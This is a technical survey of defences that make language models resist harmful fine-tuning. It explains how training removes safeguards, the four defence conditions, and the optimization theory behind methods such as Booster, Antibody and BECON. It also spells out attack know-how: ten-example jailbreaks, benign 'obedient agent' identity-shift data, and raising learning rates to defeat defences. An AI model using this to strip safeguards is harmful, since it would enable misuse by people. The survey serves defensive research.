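# Anchoring defences against harmful fine-tuning

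## Fine-tuning attacks and what a defence against them must do

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, then train it further to refuse requests for help with, say, fraud or weapons. Anyone who can continue the training can usually undo this refusal training. A fine-tuning attack is further training of a safety-trained model that removes its safeguards or restores a capability the developer had suppressed. Anchoring defences try to place or hold the weights where training on harmful examples gains the attacker little.

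"Anchoring" names a shared idea rather than an established school. Researchers who build such defences speak of tamper resistance, self-destructing models, safety anchors or immunization. The last term appears in the titles of *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. A dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model may therefore appear within a year in a model that anyone can retrain.

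### How training removes a safeguard

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For a language model, this is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each word of the target answer. Suppose the target answer to a criminal request begins with "Sure". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.001, the word adds about 6.9 to the loss, compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9.

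The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short distance against its slope:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the weights, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this update on one small batch of examples after another. The formula is the same whether or not the target answers are harmful.

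Safety training uses the same mechanism. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example dialogues that include refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train it towards answers that people prefer. Both make a refusal more likely after a harmful request, but neither has to delete what the model learned earlier about the subject. An attacker instead trains the model on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The attacker lowers the loss on these examples, called the harmful loss, while the defender wants to keep it high.

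Work published in late 2023 showed that a harmful fine-tuning attack needs very little data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) uploaded ten harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, ran five passes over them and paid less than $0.20. They then tested the model on 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the answers. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 1.8% before the attack to 88.8% after it. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model with public weights, the same ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0% in five gradient steps, and fifty examples raised it to 80.3%. The models had largely stopped refusing, and had not just memorised a few bad answers, since the test requests did not overlap with the training examples.

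The examples did not have to be harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten dialogues in which the assistant declares itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless instructions. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, but after ten passes over them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3% on test prompts that addressed the model by its new name. One pass over Alpaca, a common and benign instruction dataset, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%.

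Other teams found much the same within months. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), from a group around Domenic Rosati, reviews these early attacks. One used 100 question-and-answer pairs and worked against eight models. Another nearly eliminated refusals in a series of Llama 2 models with training that cost less than $200. As few as 15 harmful examples were enough against GPT-4's fine-tuning service. Those models are now outdated, but the weakness seems to remain, since Casper and colleagues report that attackers can still reverse state-of-the-art safety training and unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge) within dozens of steps.

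Ten dialogues cannot teach a model the contents of eleven categories of prohibited use, so most of what it produces after the attack must already have been in its weights. Qi and colleagues therefore suspect that safety training makes only surface-level changes, which would explain why so few examples can undo it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Representation Noising*. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations whether an input was harmful. A fine-tuning attack did not improve the classifier's accuracy, and they conclude that the attack draws on information the model already holds. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model may be able to recognise a harmful question without being able to answer it.

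The attack also needs little hardware. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), is now a standard way to use less. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A beside it, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A with an inner dimension of 8 hold 65,536 between them, or 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by about two thirds. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. Afterwards, the user can add BA to W₀ to get an ordinary model with no extra matrices.

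LoRA makes defence harder because attacks that use it need fewer resources. It also restricts gradient descent to a different, much smaller set of directions than full fine-tuning uses, so showing that a defence works against one method does not show that it works against the other.

### Who controls the training

A defender's options depend on who runs the training. In the open-weight setting, the attacker has the weights and controls the whole training process. In hosted fine-tuning, the user uploads data and the provider handles the rest. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this hosted threat model.

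| Who controls | Open-weight setting | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Attacker | User, though the provider can filter it or add to it |
| Loss | Attacker | Provider |
| Optimizer (the update rule and its learning rate) | Attacker | Provider |
| Number of steps | Attacker, as far as money and patience allow | Provider, sometimes with a choice left to the user |

The qualification in the last entry is necessary because OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2023 let Qi and colleagues set only the number of passes over the data.

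A provider can screen the data, change the loss, limit how far the weights move, or test the finished model before serving it. Mixing safety examples into the training data also helps. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of them to 100 harmful examples, the rate of worst-rated answers after training fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than ten times the original model's rate.

The defender has none of these chances in the open-weight setting. Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable any filter outside the model, and that a developer has no reliable way to recall released copies. An anchoring defence can restrict how the weights change during hosted fine-tuning, but for an open release it can only choose the weights from which the attacker starts. The same limit applies if someone steals the weights of a closed model.

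### Four conditions for a defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions for a successful defence, which much of the later work has adopted. It assumes an attacker with plenty of harmful data but too little compute to train a comparable model from scratch. This assumption matters because an attacker with enough compute could train a model without safeguards instead of removing them from an existing one.

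The first condition is resistance. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and the highest acceptable level of it. Under strong resistance, the model stays below this threshold however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, the model crosses it, but only after more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so weak resistance is the realistic aim and the question is how much an attack costs. They note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

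More ordinary safety training does not meet this condition. Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat to refuse 10,000 unsafe questions, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples. A classifier that scores answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) gave the attacked model's answers an average of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the model that underwent the same attack without the extra training.

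A defence must also meet the stability condition, which requires the model to remain about as good at harmless tasks as it was before. Gradient ascent can violate this condition. It reverses the sign of the update to increase the loss on harmful text, and because that loss has no upper limit, training can continue until the model's general command of language suffers. Rosati and colleagues therefore add a second term that keeps the loss on harmless text low.

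A defence must generalize because defenders do not know which examples an attacker will use. The attack may use unseen examples from the same domain or, harder to defend against, a different kind of harm. Rosati and colleagues propose a defence that scrambles the model's internal activations on harmful text. When they left out whole categories, such as violence or crime, while building the defence and then attacked with those categories, the average harmfulness score stayed at 0.14 or below. But all the categories came from a single dataset, and an attack with harmful questions from another collection, HEX-PHI, broke the defence.

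The last condition, trainability, is that the defended model can learn harmless tasks in roughly as many steps as the undefended one. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* includes a small demonstration of a defence that fails this condition. The defence lowered the loss on refusals while raising the loss on harmful answers. After 75 steps of attack, GPT-4 rated the model's answers no more harmful than before, and the loss on ordinary text had held steady. But the model could no longer learn the simple task of turning sentences about video games into structured records, and its answers to harmful questions had become strings of disconnected words. Its resistance to attack was also weak, since a slightly higher learning rate was enough to teach it harmful behaviour.

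Definitions differ on whether a defended model must remain trainable on harmless tasks. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls this optional, because a model nobody can fine-tune is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* includes it in the definition, which requires that the model be difficult to train on the harmful task but not on other tasks. The stricter definition seems better for open releases, because people download open weights largely to adapt them. If the defence blocks that, honest users have a reason to find out how to remove it and share the result. The stricter definition is also what makes the problem hard, because gradient descent works the same way on harmful and harmless data, and the defender has to slow it down only on the harmful data.

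### What the tests measure

Most tests of these defences report a harmful score, which is the percentage of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model flags. The score therefore depends on a dataset and a classifier. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides both. Its dataset has 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs covering 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. Its moderation model judges a question and its answer together, so a responsible reply to a harmful question counts as safe. Human annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label only about 82% of the time, so a difference of a point or two between defences means little. The score also can't be compared directly with the other figures above, because Qi and colleagues counted answers to which GPT-4 gave its worst rating, and Rosati and colleagues averaged a classifier's output.

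A harmful score measures whether a model complies, not whether its instructions would work. To measure dangerous knowledge, researchers use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of roughly 4,000 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing yields 25% accuracy. The questions cover precursors and components of hazardous knowledge, because publishing the hazardous knowledge itself would help people misuse it. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to assist in misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. WMDP matters most for relearning attacks, in which an attacker fine-tunes a model to restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, trying to raise its accuracy from near 25%.

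The third measure is accuracy on benign tasks, which takes two forms. Accuracy on general benchmarks just after the defence is applied measures stability. Accuracy on a harmless task after fine-tuning on that task, which Huang and colleagues call fine-tune accuracy, measures whether the model can still learn. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to classify the sentiment of short texts while mixing in a growing share of harmful examples. The harmful score rose with that share, but accuracy on the sentiment task barely changed, so a provider who checked only whether the customer's task worked would miss the increase in harmful behaviour. Checking only the harmful score can also mislead, because a model that answers every question with gibberish gets a very low harmful score, and only its benign accuracy shows that it is useless.

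## What makes gradient descent slow: gradient size, curvature and direction

How much a defender can achieve by choosing the released weights depends on what a single training step does to the harmful loss.

### What one step gains

Write g for the gradient of the harmful loss at the current weights θ, and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change as the weights move. For a short step, a Taylor expansion gives

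L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖² + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the slope stayed constant, the loss would fall by η‖g‖². The last term corrects for curvature. Where the loss curves upwards along the gradient, the slope gets gentler during the step, so the attacker gains less.

Let c = gᵀHg/‖g‖² be the curvature along the gradient. The loss then changes by −η‖g‖²(1 − ηc/2). If c is positive, the largest decrease possible in one step is ‖g‖²/(2c), at η = 1/c. The decrease falls to zero at η = 2/c, and larger learning rates increase the loss. Halving the gradient's norm cuts the largest possible decrease to a quarter, and doubling the curvature cuts it to a half.

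So a defender can slow the attacker with a small gradient or high curvature. The goal in both cases is a stall, meaning training in which the harmful loss hardly falls over all the steps in the attacker's budget. Training can stall on a plateau, a region where the harmful loss is high and its gradient is small, or because the curvature is so high that every stable step is tiny.

The expansion tracks only the loss, but the attacker wants a low loss only as a means to a harmful ability, which suggests another kind of defence. If A(θ) measures that ability, say by the quality of the model's answers to harmful questions outside the training set, the same step changes A by about −η gᵀ∇A. When g is nearly perpendicular to ∇A, the loss falls while the ability barely changes. Drift is descent of this kind, which moves the weights without producing a usable harmful model. For example, a model might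 lower its loss by picking up the length, tone and common words of the harmful answers without getting better at their content.

### Curvature caps the learning rate

A surface with only two weights is enough to show most of what matters:

L(x, y) = ½(100x² + 0.01y²)

This is a valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. Its Hessian is diagonal, with entries 100 and 0.01. These are its largest and smallest singular values, σmax and σmin, which here are the curvatures across the valley and along it.

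Each update multiplies x by 1 − 100η. With η below 0.01, x shrinks steadily towards zero. Between 0.01 and 0.02, it overshoots zero at every step but still gets closer to it. Above 0.02, it moves further away. At η = 0.03 the factor is −2, so an x that starts at one millionth exceeds 1 after 20 steps and adds about 55 to the loss. More generally, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* proves that if a surface's curvature never exceeds σmax, gradient descent lowers the loss at every step when η is below 2/σmax. The direction with the highest curvature therefore limits η for all the others, including those in which a far longer step would be safe.

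If training starts at (0, 10), on the valley floor, the initial loss is 0.5 and the gradient has length 0.1. With η = 0.01, each step multiplies y by 0.9999, so plain gradient descent needs about 3,466 steps to halve the loss.

Adam, a popular alternative to plain descent, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When a gradient keeps the same sign and changes little, the result is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about η however small the gradient is. Halving the loss requires y to fall from 10 to about 7.07. At η = 0.01, this takes about 293 Adam steps if each step has length exactly η. With Adam's default settings, the averages lag behind the shrinking gradient, which raises the number to roughly 316.

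These step sizes were chosen for the example, and the same η has a different effect in each method. With η just below its stability limit of 0.02, plain descent would need about 1,733 steps, and Adam would also be faster with a larger η. The example also favours Adam because the level direction coincides with a single weight. If that direction were an unequal mixture of many weights, moving each of them by the same amount would also push the model up the steep sides. Still, Adam cancels much of the effect of a small gradient, and attackers seldom use plain descent. The attacks in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* use AdamW, a close variant of Adam.

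### Why a high condition number does not prove slow training

The condition number κ is σmax/σmin, which is 10,000 for the valley. It comes into this literature through a classical result about strongly convex surfaces, which curve upwards by at least some positive amount in every direction at every point. On such a surface, with a suitable constant learning rate,

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²

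where θ_0 is the starting point, θ_t the position after t steps and θ* the minimum. When κ is large, 1 − 1/κ is close to 1 and the right-hand side falls very slowly. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* infers that a larger condition number means slower convergence, and builds its definition of an immunized model on this. It studies an attacker who trains only a final linear layer on top of the model's features. The condition number for the harmful task must be far higher with those features than with the raw inputs, and for the benign task it must be no higher.

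But the inequality only gives an upper limit on the remaining distance, and the weights may be much closer to the minimum. If the starting point moves from (0, 10) to (0.1, 0), on the side of the valley, κ is still 10,000 and the loss is still 0.5. The gradient now has length 10, and a single step with η = 0.01 lands exactly on the minimum, even though the classical bound still allows 99.99% of the original squared distance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* accordingly treats a high condition number as necessary but not sufficient for slow convergence.

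### A bound that includes the gradient

The paper's Theorem 3.3 bounds the remaining loss from both sides. Write gap_t for L(θ_t) − L*, where L* is the lowest loss on the surface, and g_i for the gradient at step i. If κ is above 2 and η lies between 1/(κσmax) and 2/σmax, then

gap_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^{t+1} gap_0 + [(σmax η − 1)²/(2σmax)] Σ (1 − 1/κ)^{t−i} ‖g_i‖²

gap_{t+1} ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t+1)} gap_0 − (η − 1/(κσmax))(1 − 1/κ²) Σ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t−i)} ‖g_i‖²

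Each sum runs from i = 0 to t. The paper starts the sums at i = 1, but the recursion in its proof gives i = 0. This matters because g_0, the gradient at the released weights, is the only one a defender sets directly. For learning rates below 1/(κσmax), the theorem has a similar lower bound.

A defender wants the lower bound to stay high. A larger κ keeps its first term close to the starting gap, and smaller gradients reduce the amount the second term subtracts. The paper therefore concludes that a defence should both raise the condition number and shrink the harmful gradient. In the valley, starting from (0, 10) with η = 0.01, the theorem bounds the loss after 1,000 steps between 0.29 and 0.45, and the true value is 0.41. The lower bound weakens as training goes on, and after about 4,050 steps it is negative and no longer constrains the loss.

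The condition number does less work here than the formula suggests. The proof starts from the fact that on an upward-curving surface, one step can't lower the loss by more than η‖g‖². The condition number enters the lower bound only when the proof swaps part of this gradient term for a multiple of the remaining gap, which makes the bound looser. A simpler bound follows from the same assumptions. With a stable learning rate, gradient descent never lengthens the gradient on such a surface, so T steps lower the loss by at most Tη‖g_0‖². Since η must stay below 2/σmax, lowering the loss by an amount Δ takes

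T > σmax Δ / (2‖g_0‖²)

steps. In the valley this means more than 1,250 steps to halve the loss at any learning rate below the limit, and at least 2,500 at η = 0.01, where the true number is 3,466. The largest curvature caps the learning rate, the gradient limits the gain per step, and the smallest curvature does not appear at all.

### How far real models depart from the assumptions

These bounds assume that the loss surface has positive curvature everywhere and a lowest point, and that each step uses the whole training set. None of these assumptions holds in general for a language model. In LoRA, for instance, doubling the matrix B and halving A leaves their product, and so the loss, unchanged. The loss surface therefore can't be strongly convex, because a strongly convex surface has exactly one lowest point.

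Negative curvature is the more damaging departure because it makes the simpler bound fail. That bound relies on the gradient never growing, but where the surface bends downwards, the gradient grows as descent proceeds. Along a direction with curvature −1, a learning rate of 0.01 lengthens the gradient by 1% per step, or tenfold in about 231 steps. A gradient that is tiny at the released weights may therefore be much larger a few hundred steps into an attack, so a defender learns little about the later gradient by measuring it at release.

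Attackers also work with small batches, which makes each gradient a noisy estimate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* analyses only deterministic full-batch descent and leaves the stochastic case to future work. Its default attacks use 16 examples per step with AdamW and LoRA. The theorem is a good reason to try the defence, but its guarantee doesn't cover the attacks in the paper's tests.

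### A high plateau needs a nearly level direction

A small gradient usually means that training is almost finished. An obvious worry about plateaus is therefore that a model with a small harmful gradient may already be close to a harmful one. On a strongly convex surface,

gap ≤ ‖g‖²/(2σmin), and therefore σmin ≤ ‖g‖²/(2 gap)

At (0, 10) in the valley, the right-hand side of the second inequality is 0.01/(2 × 0.5) = 0.01, which equals the curvature of the valley floor. If the harmful loss is instead 2 above its minimum and the gradient has length 0.01, the surface must have a curvature of 0.000025 or less in some direction. Under these assumptions, a high plateau requires very low curvature in at least one direction, which for a given σmax means a large condition number. A large condition number does not imply a high plateau, as the one-step descent from (0.1, 0) showed.

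*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* uses the first inequality to address this worry. Its algorithm, BECON, deliberately lowers σmin, so a small gradient no longer implies a small gap. This shows only that the gap can be large. More convincing evidence that it is large comes from the BECON-treated Llama 2 model, which had a harmful score of 0.67% before any attack.

Researchers disagree on whether flattening the harmful loss helps. According to *Antibody* (2026), a flat harmful loss makes safety behaviour harder to remove, even when the attacker trains on new harmful examples. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, expect naive flattening to fail, because lower curvature permits a higher learning rate. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "flat", which can mean a small gradient or a low curvature. If we replace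 the valley with an evenly shallow bowl, L = ½ × 0.01(x² + y²), and start again from (0, 10), the loss and gradient at that point are the same as before, but the stability limit rises from 0.02 to 200, and one step with η = 100 reaches the minimum. So a small gradient delays plain descent only if something, such as the valley's steep sides, prevents the attacker from raising the learning rate.

Tests on real models also show that relearning speed depends heavily on the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues ran relearning attacks on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was only 55.8% after 510 steps, but at 5 × 10⁻⁶ it passed 60% in 40 steps. Testing only at the lower rate would have made the model look far more resistant than it was.

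### Which levers a defender can pull

Rosati and colleagues analyse defences through iteration complexity, the number of steps an optimizer needs to reach a given target. Let S be a number such that the gradient never changes by more than S times the distance moved. S is at least as large as the Hessian's largest singular value. Let D be the distance from the released weights to the harmful solution. They use two standard results:

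- Plain gradient descent finds a point where the gradient is no longer than ε within (SD)²/ε² steps.
- Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum from earlier steps, brings the loss on a convex surface to within ε of its minimum in about √(2SD²/ε) − 1 steps.

Both numbers grow with S and D, but they are upper bounds on the steps an attacker needs, so they do not prove that a large S or D makes an attack slow. In the valley, S is 100 and D is 10. The first result guarantees that shortening the gradient from 0.1 to 0.01 takes at most 10 billion steps, but plain descent with η = 0.01 takes only about 23,000. The second result is more useful to an attacker because it guarantees that Nesterov's method halves the loss within 282 steps, compared with 3,466 for plain descent at η = 0.01. No method using only gradients can beat Nesterov's rate on the hardest convex surfaces, but nothing ensures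 that a defended model has such a surface.

Rosati and colleagues consider trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum, where the harmful loss is high but lower than at any nearby point, so gradient descent cannot leave. They reject this because theory suggests that such minima are rare in deep networks and may not always exist, and because finding one is computationally intractable. An attacker could also escape by adding random noise to the steps. The objections about rarity and intractability are weaker for a plateau, which needn't be a minimum and only has to take too long to cross, but the objection about noise still applies.

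They also reject increasing D. A pretrained model's weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and defences that used gradient ascent to push the weights away have proved ineffective. This seems right for a model that has already learned the harmful material, but their tests suggest that distance may matter more when the model never learned it. They tested a model from *Deep Ignorance*, a project that filtered hazardous text out of the pretraining data. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, this model needed about 126 steps to pass 60% on the biology questions, while the ordinary Llama model needed 10. The two models differ in more than the filtering, so the comparison is only suggestive. Filtering also happens during pretraining, so it can't help a developer whose model is already trained.

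Rosati and colleagues instead target curvature. They observe that many language models stop learning once the learning rate drops below about 10⁻⁶, because the updates become too small to have any effect. By the 2/σmax rule, plain gradient descent would then have no learning rate that is both stable and effective if the largest curvature exceeded two million. Their method, SpecDef, tries to raise curvature this far by increasing the largest singular values of selected weight matrices. They reject making the gradients too noisy for an attacker to estimate, because researchers easily broke similar defences for image classifiers.

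### Steps in a useless direction

A defence might instead block the particular directions in which harmful training moves the weights. If this leaves a part g⊥ of the gradient, the one-step expansion shows that a short step still lowers the loss by about η‖g⊥‖². Blocking 90% of the gradient's squared length therefore slows the attacker about tenfold at first, but a learning rate ten times higher makes up for this wherever the curvature allows steps that large.

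*Safety Anchor* (2026) takes this argument further. It claims that an attacker can always find a path that is at right angles to every blocked subspace and still lowers the harmful loss, because the harmful gradient spreads over a vast number of directions. This is plausible because LoRA attacks succeed even though LoRA trains only a few directions, which depend partly on random starting values. Even if such a path always exists, how much the block slows an attacker depends on the size of the gradient that remains outside the blocked subspaces.

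The argument covers only the loss, though, and does not rule out drift. A defender could let the harmful loss fall but arrange for the descent to end in an unusable model. Whether that counts as a successful defence depends on the scoring. Rosati and colleagues count a ruined model as a success for the defender, and end a run when the model passes 60% on the harmful task or when its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per word, has doubled. SpecDef ruins the model through unstable steps rather than drift, but the attacker ends up with an unusable model either way. The attacker loses only the time and compute used in that run, and can go back to the original download and try a lower learning rate or a different loss.

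## Flattening the harmful loss around the released weights

A developer can train a model to have a small harmful gradient at release. Safety training already changes the weights, so the developer adds a penalty to it that is large at weights where a harmful training step would make quick progress.

### Booster simulates one step of the attack

In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model either on harmful examples or on SST2, a benign dataset for classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Training on harmful examples raised the harmful score and sharply lowered the harmful loss, even on examples the model had never seen. Training on SST2 barely changed the harmful score and slightly raised the harmful loss. They concluded that steps along the harmful gradient cause the damage. But SST2 is a very narrow task, and Qi and colleagues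 had already found that one pass over ordinary instructions can make a model less safe.

Booster's remedy is to make such a step less rewarding. Write R(θ) for the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, and u = g/‖g‖ for the harmful gradient scaled to length one. L is again the harmful loss. During safety training, Booster minimizes

R(θ) + λ [L(θ) − L(θ − αu)]

The bracket is the amount by which the harmful loss falls after one step of length α in the attacker's direction, and λ sets how heavily this counts. With the Hessian H, a Taylor expansion gives

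L(θ) − L(θ − αu) ≈ α‖g‖ − (α²/2) uᵀHu

For a short step the last term is negligible, so the penalty is roughly the step length times the length of the gradient.

In the valley from the previous section, the loss and the condition number are the same at (0, 10), on the valley floor, and at (0.1, 0), on the steep side. A step with α = 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.00995 at the first point, very close to α‖g‖ = 0.01, and by 0.5 at the second. The penalty is therefore about 50 times larger on the steep side, where the attacker can make quick progress.

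Computing the penalty's exact gradient would require second derivatives, because u also depends on θ. Huang and colleagues avoid this by treating u as constant, which reduces the gradient to a difference between two ordinary gradients, ∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ − αu). For a short step, this difference is about αHu, which is also the gradient of α‖g‖, so treating u as constant changes the gradient little. Each update takes three forward and backward passes, one on refusals and two on harmful examples.

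Both approximations get worse as a defence succeeds, because ‖g‖ is then no longer large compared with α times the curvature. The penalty can then also favour weights from which an attacker can still lower the harmful loss. At (0.01, 0) in the valley, a step of length 0.1 overshoots the minimum and raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.405, so the penalty is negative, even though a step one tenth as long would land exactly on the minimum. A penalty with a fixed α measures the effect of only one step size, and an attacker can choose another.

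### A flat safety loss is not a flat harmful loss

Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request with only two words, "I", which starts a refusal, and "Sure". It computes a raw score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. The gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the two scores has length 0.0014, while that of the harmful loss has length 1.41. So a model that refuses confidently is on a nearly flat part of the refusal loss and, with respect to the scores, on the steepest part of the harmful loss. This may be one reason ordinary safety training is so easy to undo.

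The gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the weights is its gradient with respect to the scores, multiplied by a matrix that describes how each score responds to each weight. If the model keeps refusing, the gradient with respect to the scores stays large. To create a plateau, Booster's penalty must therefore make the scores insensitive to the weights on harmful requests, or make the contributions of different words and examples cancel out.

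Some unlearning researchers instead try to flatten the safety or unlearning loss. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that keeps a loss low even after the worst small change to the weights. According to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Fan and colleagues (2025) use it to move an unlearned model into a flat region of the loss and so hinder relearning. In general, the method minimizes the largest value of the unlearning loss U(θ + δ) over all changes δ to the weights θ of length at most ρ.

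The two kinds of flatness coincide in one case. If the developer unlearns by gradient ascent, U is −L, and the largest value of U near θ equals

−L(θ) + [L(θ) − min L(θ + δ)]

Booster estimates the bracketed quantity with its single step. With other unlearning losses the two can differ, as in the two-word example. A wide flat region in the safety loss means the attacker has to move the weights further before the safeguards fail, while a small harmful gradient shortens each plain gradient step.

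### Antibody adds a constraint and reweights the user's data

*Antibody* starts from the same bracket, which it calls the sharpness of the harmful loss, but turns the penalty into a constraint. Among the models for which sharpness is as low as possible, it looks for the one with the lowest refusal loss. In practice it also estimates the minimum with one normalized gradient step, so the quantity it computes is Booster's. The difference lies in λ. Write a for the gradient of the refusal loss and s for the gradient of the sharpness. Antibody updates the weights along a + λs, with

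λ = max(0, ξ − aᵀs/‖s‖²)

where ξ sets the minimum progress on flatness that each step must make. Suppose s has length 1 and ξ is 0.1. If aᵀs is 0.2, the refusal step already flattens the harmful loss enough, and λ is zero. If aᵀs is −0.3, the refusal step would make the harmful loss sharper, and λ rises to 0.4 to compensate. A constant λ gives Booster again.

Antibody's other component acts during the user's fine-tuning, so it works only where the provider runs the training. Even small harmful gradients can add up over many updates, as *Antibody* points out. The provider therefore gives every example in a batch a score,

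r = log [p(target answer) / p(refusal)]

and turns the scores into weights that sum to one, with exp(r/τ) as the relative weight of each example. A model that still refuses harmful requests finds a refusal far more likely than the harmful target, so harmful examples get low scores. With τ = 1, an example that scores 2 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores −3. The scheme depends on the model's own refusals, which the attack is trying to remove. To protect it, Antibody adds a term to safety training that keeps refusals likely even after a simulated harmful step.

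The standard test is to fine-tune Llama-2-7B for 20 passes on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. The benign examples come from SST2, the news classification task AG News, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the harmful score was 23.94% with ordinary safety training and 1.24% with Antibody. When the harmful share varied from 5% to 25%, Antibody's score stayed between 0.95% and 1.29%. Antibody did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. It scored 24.18%, while Lisa, a method that mixes safety examples into fine-tuning, scored 11.44%. This may be because harmful requests look more like open-ended instructions than like film reviews, but the AlpacaEval run also used 100 passes instead of 20 and only one random seed.

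Flattening accounts for about half of the reduction on GSM8K. With the sharpness constraint alone, the harmful score fell from 23.94% to 13.02%. Reweighting the examples lowered it further to 4.44%, and adding the refusal term lowered it to 1.24%. Booster scored 9.06% in the same test, so the adaptive λ seems to have done worse than a constant one. An open-weight release would keep only the part of Antibody that acts before fine-tuning, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports a harmful score of 10.87% for that part.

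### Perturbing the activations as well

Another way to extend Booster is to combine it with Vaccine, an earlier defence that perturbs the outputs of the model's attention layers during safety training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a single update, adding Booster's difference of harmful gradients, multiplied by λ, to a refusal gradient computed with perturbed activations. Each update takes about as much compute as four ordinary ones.

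Akram and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with one pass of fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples. All three defended versions had refused every test request before the attack. Afterwards, the refusal rate was 20% with the combined method, 30% with Vaccine alone and 50% with Booster alone. On OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower scores mean safer text, outputs scored 0.315 with the combined method, 0.411 with Vaccine and 0.401 with Booster. Akram and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which perturbing the activations makes the content safer and Booster's term preserves refusals.

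The evidence for this trade-off is very weak. The test had only ten prompts, and repeating the combined method with identical settings changed the refusal rate from 20% to 40%. Across values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, the refusal rate stayed between 30% and 40%, with no clear trend. The default λ was 0.001, whereas the similar term in BECON has a weight of 5, so Booster's term may have had little effect. Akram and colleagues did not test an undefended model, and they describe their result as an observed pattern that needs a larger evaluation.

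### How BECON tries to stretch the curvature

BECON, the algorithm from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, keeps Booster's penalty and, in line with the paper's Theorem 3.3, adds two terms meant to raise the condition number. The full objective is

R + λ₁ P + λ₂ min‖g_k‖² − λ₃ max‖g_k‖²

The plateau term, P, is a weighted average of how much the loss on each harmful example falls after a simulated step of length ρ. For example i, BECON measures this fall as ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_i(θ − ρu) and weights it in proportion to exp(Δ_i/τ), where Δ_i is the absolute size of the change. With the default τ of 0.5, an example whose loss falls by 1.0 gets about six times the weight of one whose loss falls by 0.1. Oddly, using the absolute value means that an example whose loss rises sharply also gets a large weight and counts in the defence's favour.

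The weighting makes little difference in practice. In one comparison on Llama-2-7B, the plateau term alone scored 13.07% on SST2, 15.93% on AG News and 8.92% on GSM8K. Booster scored 14.31%, 15.88% and 9.06%.

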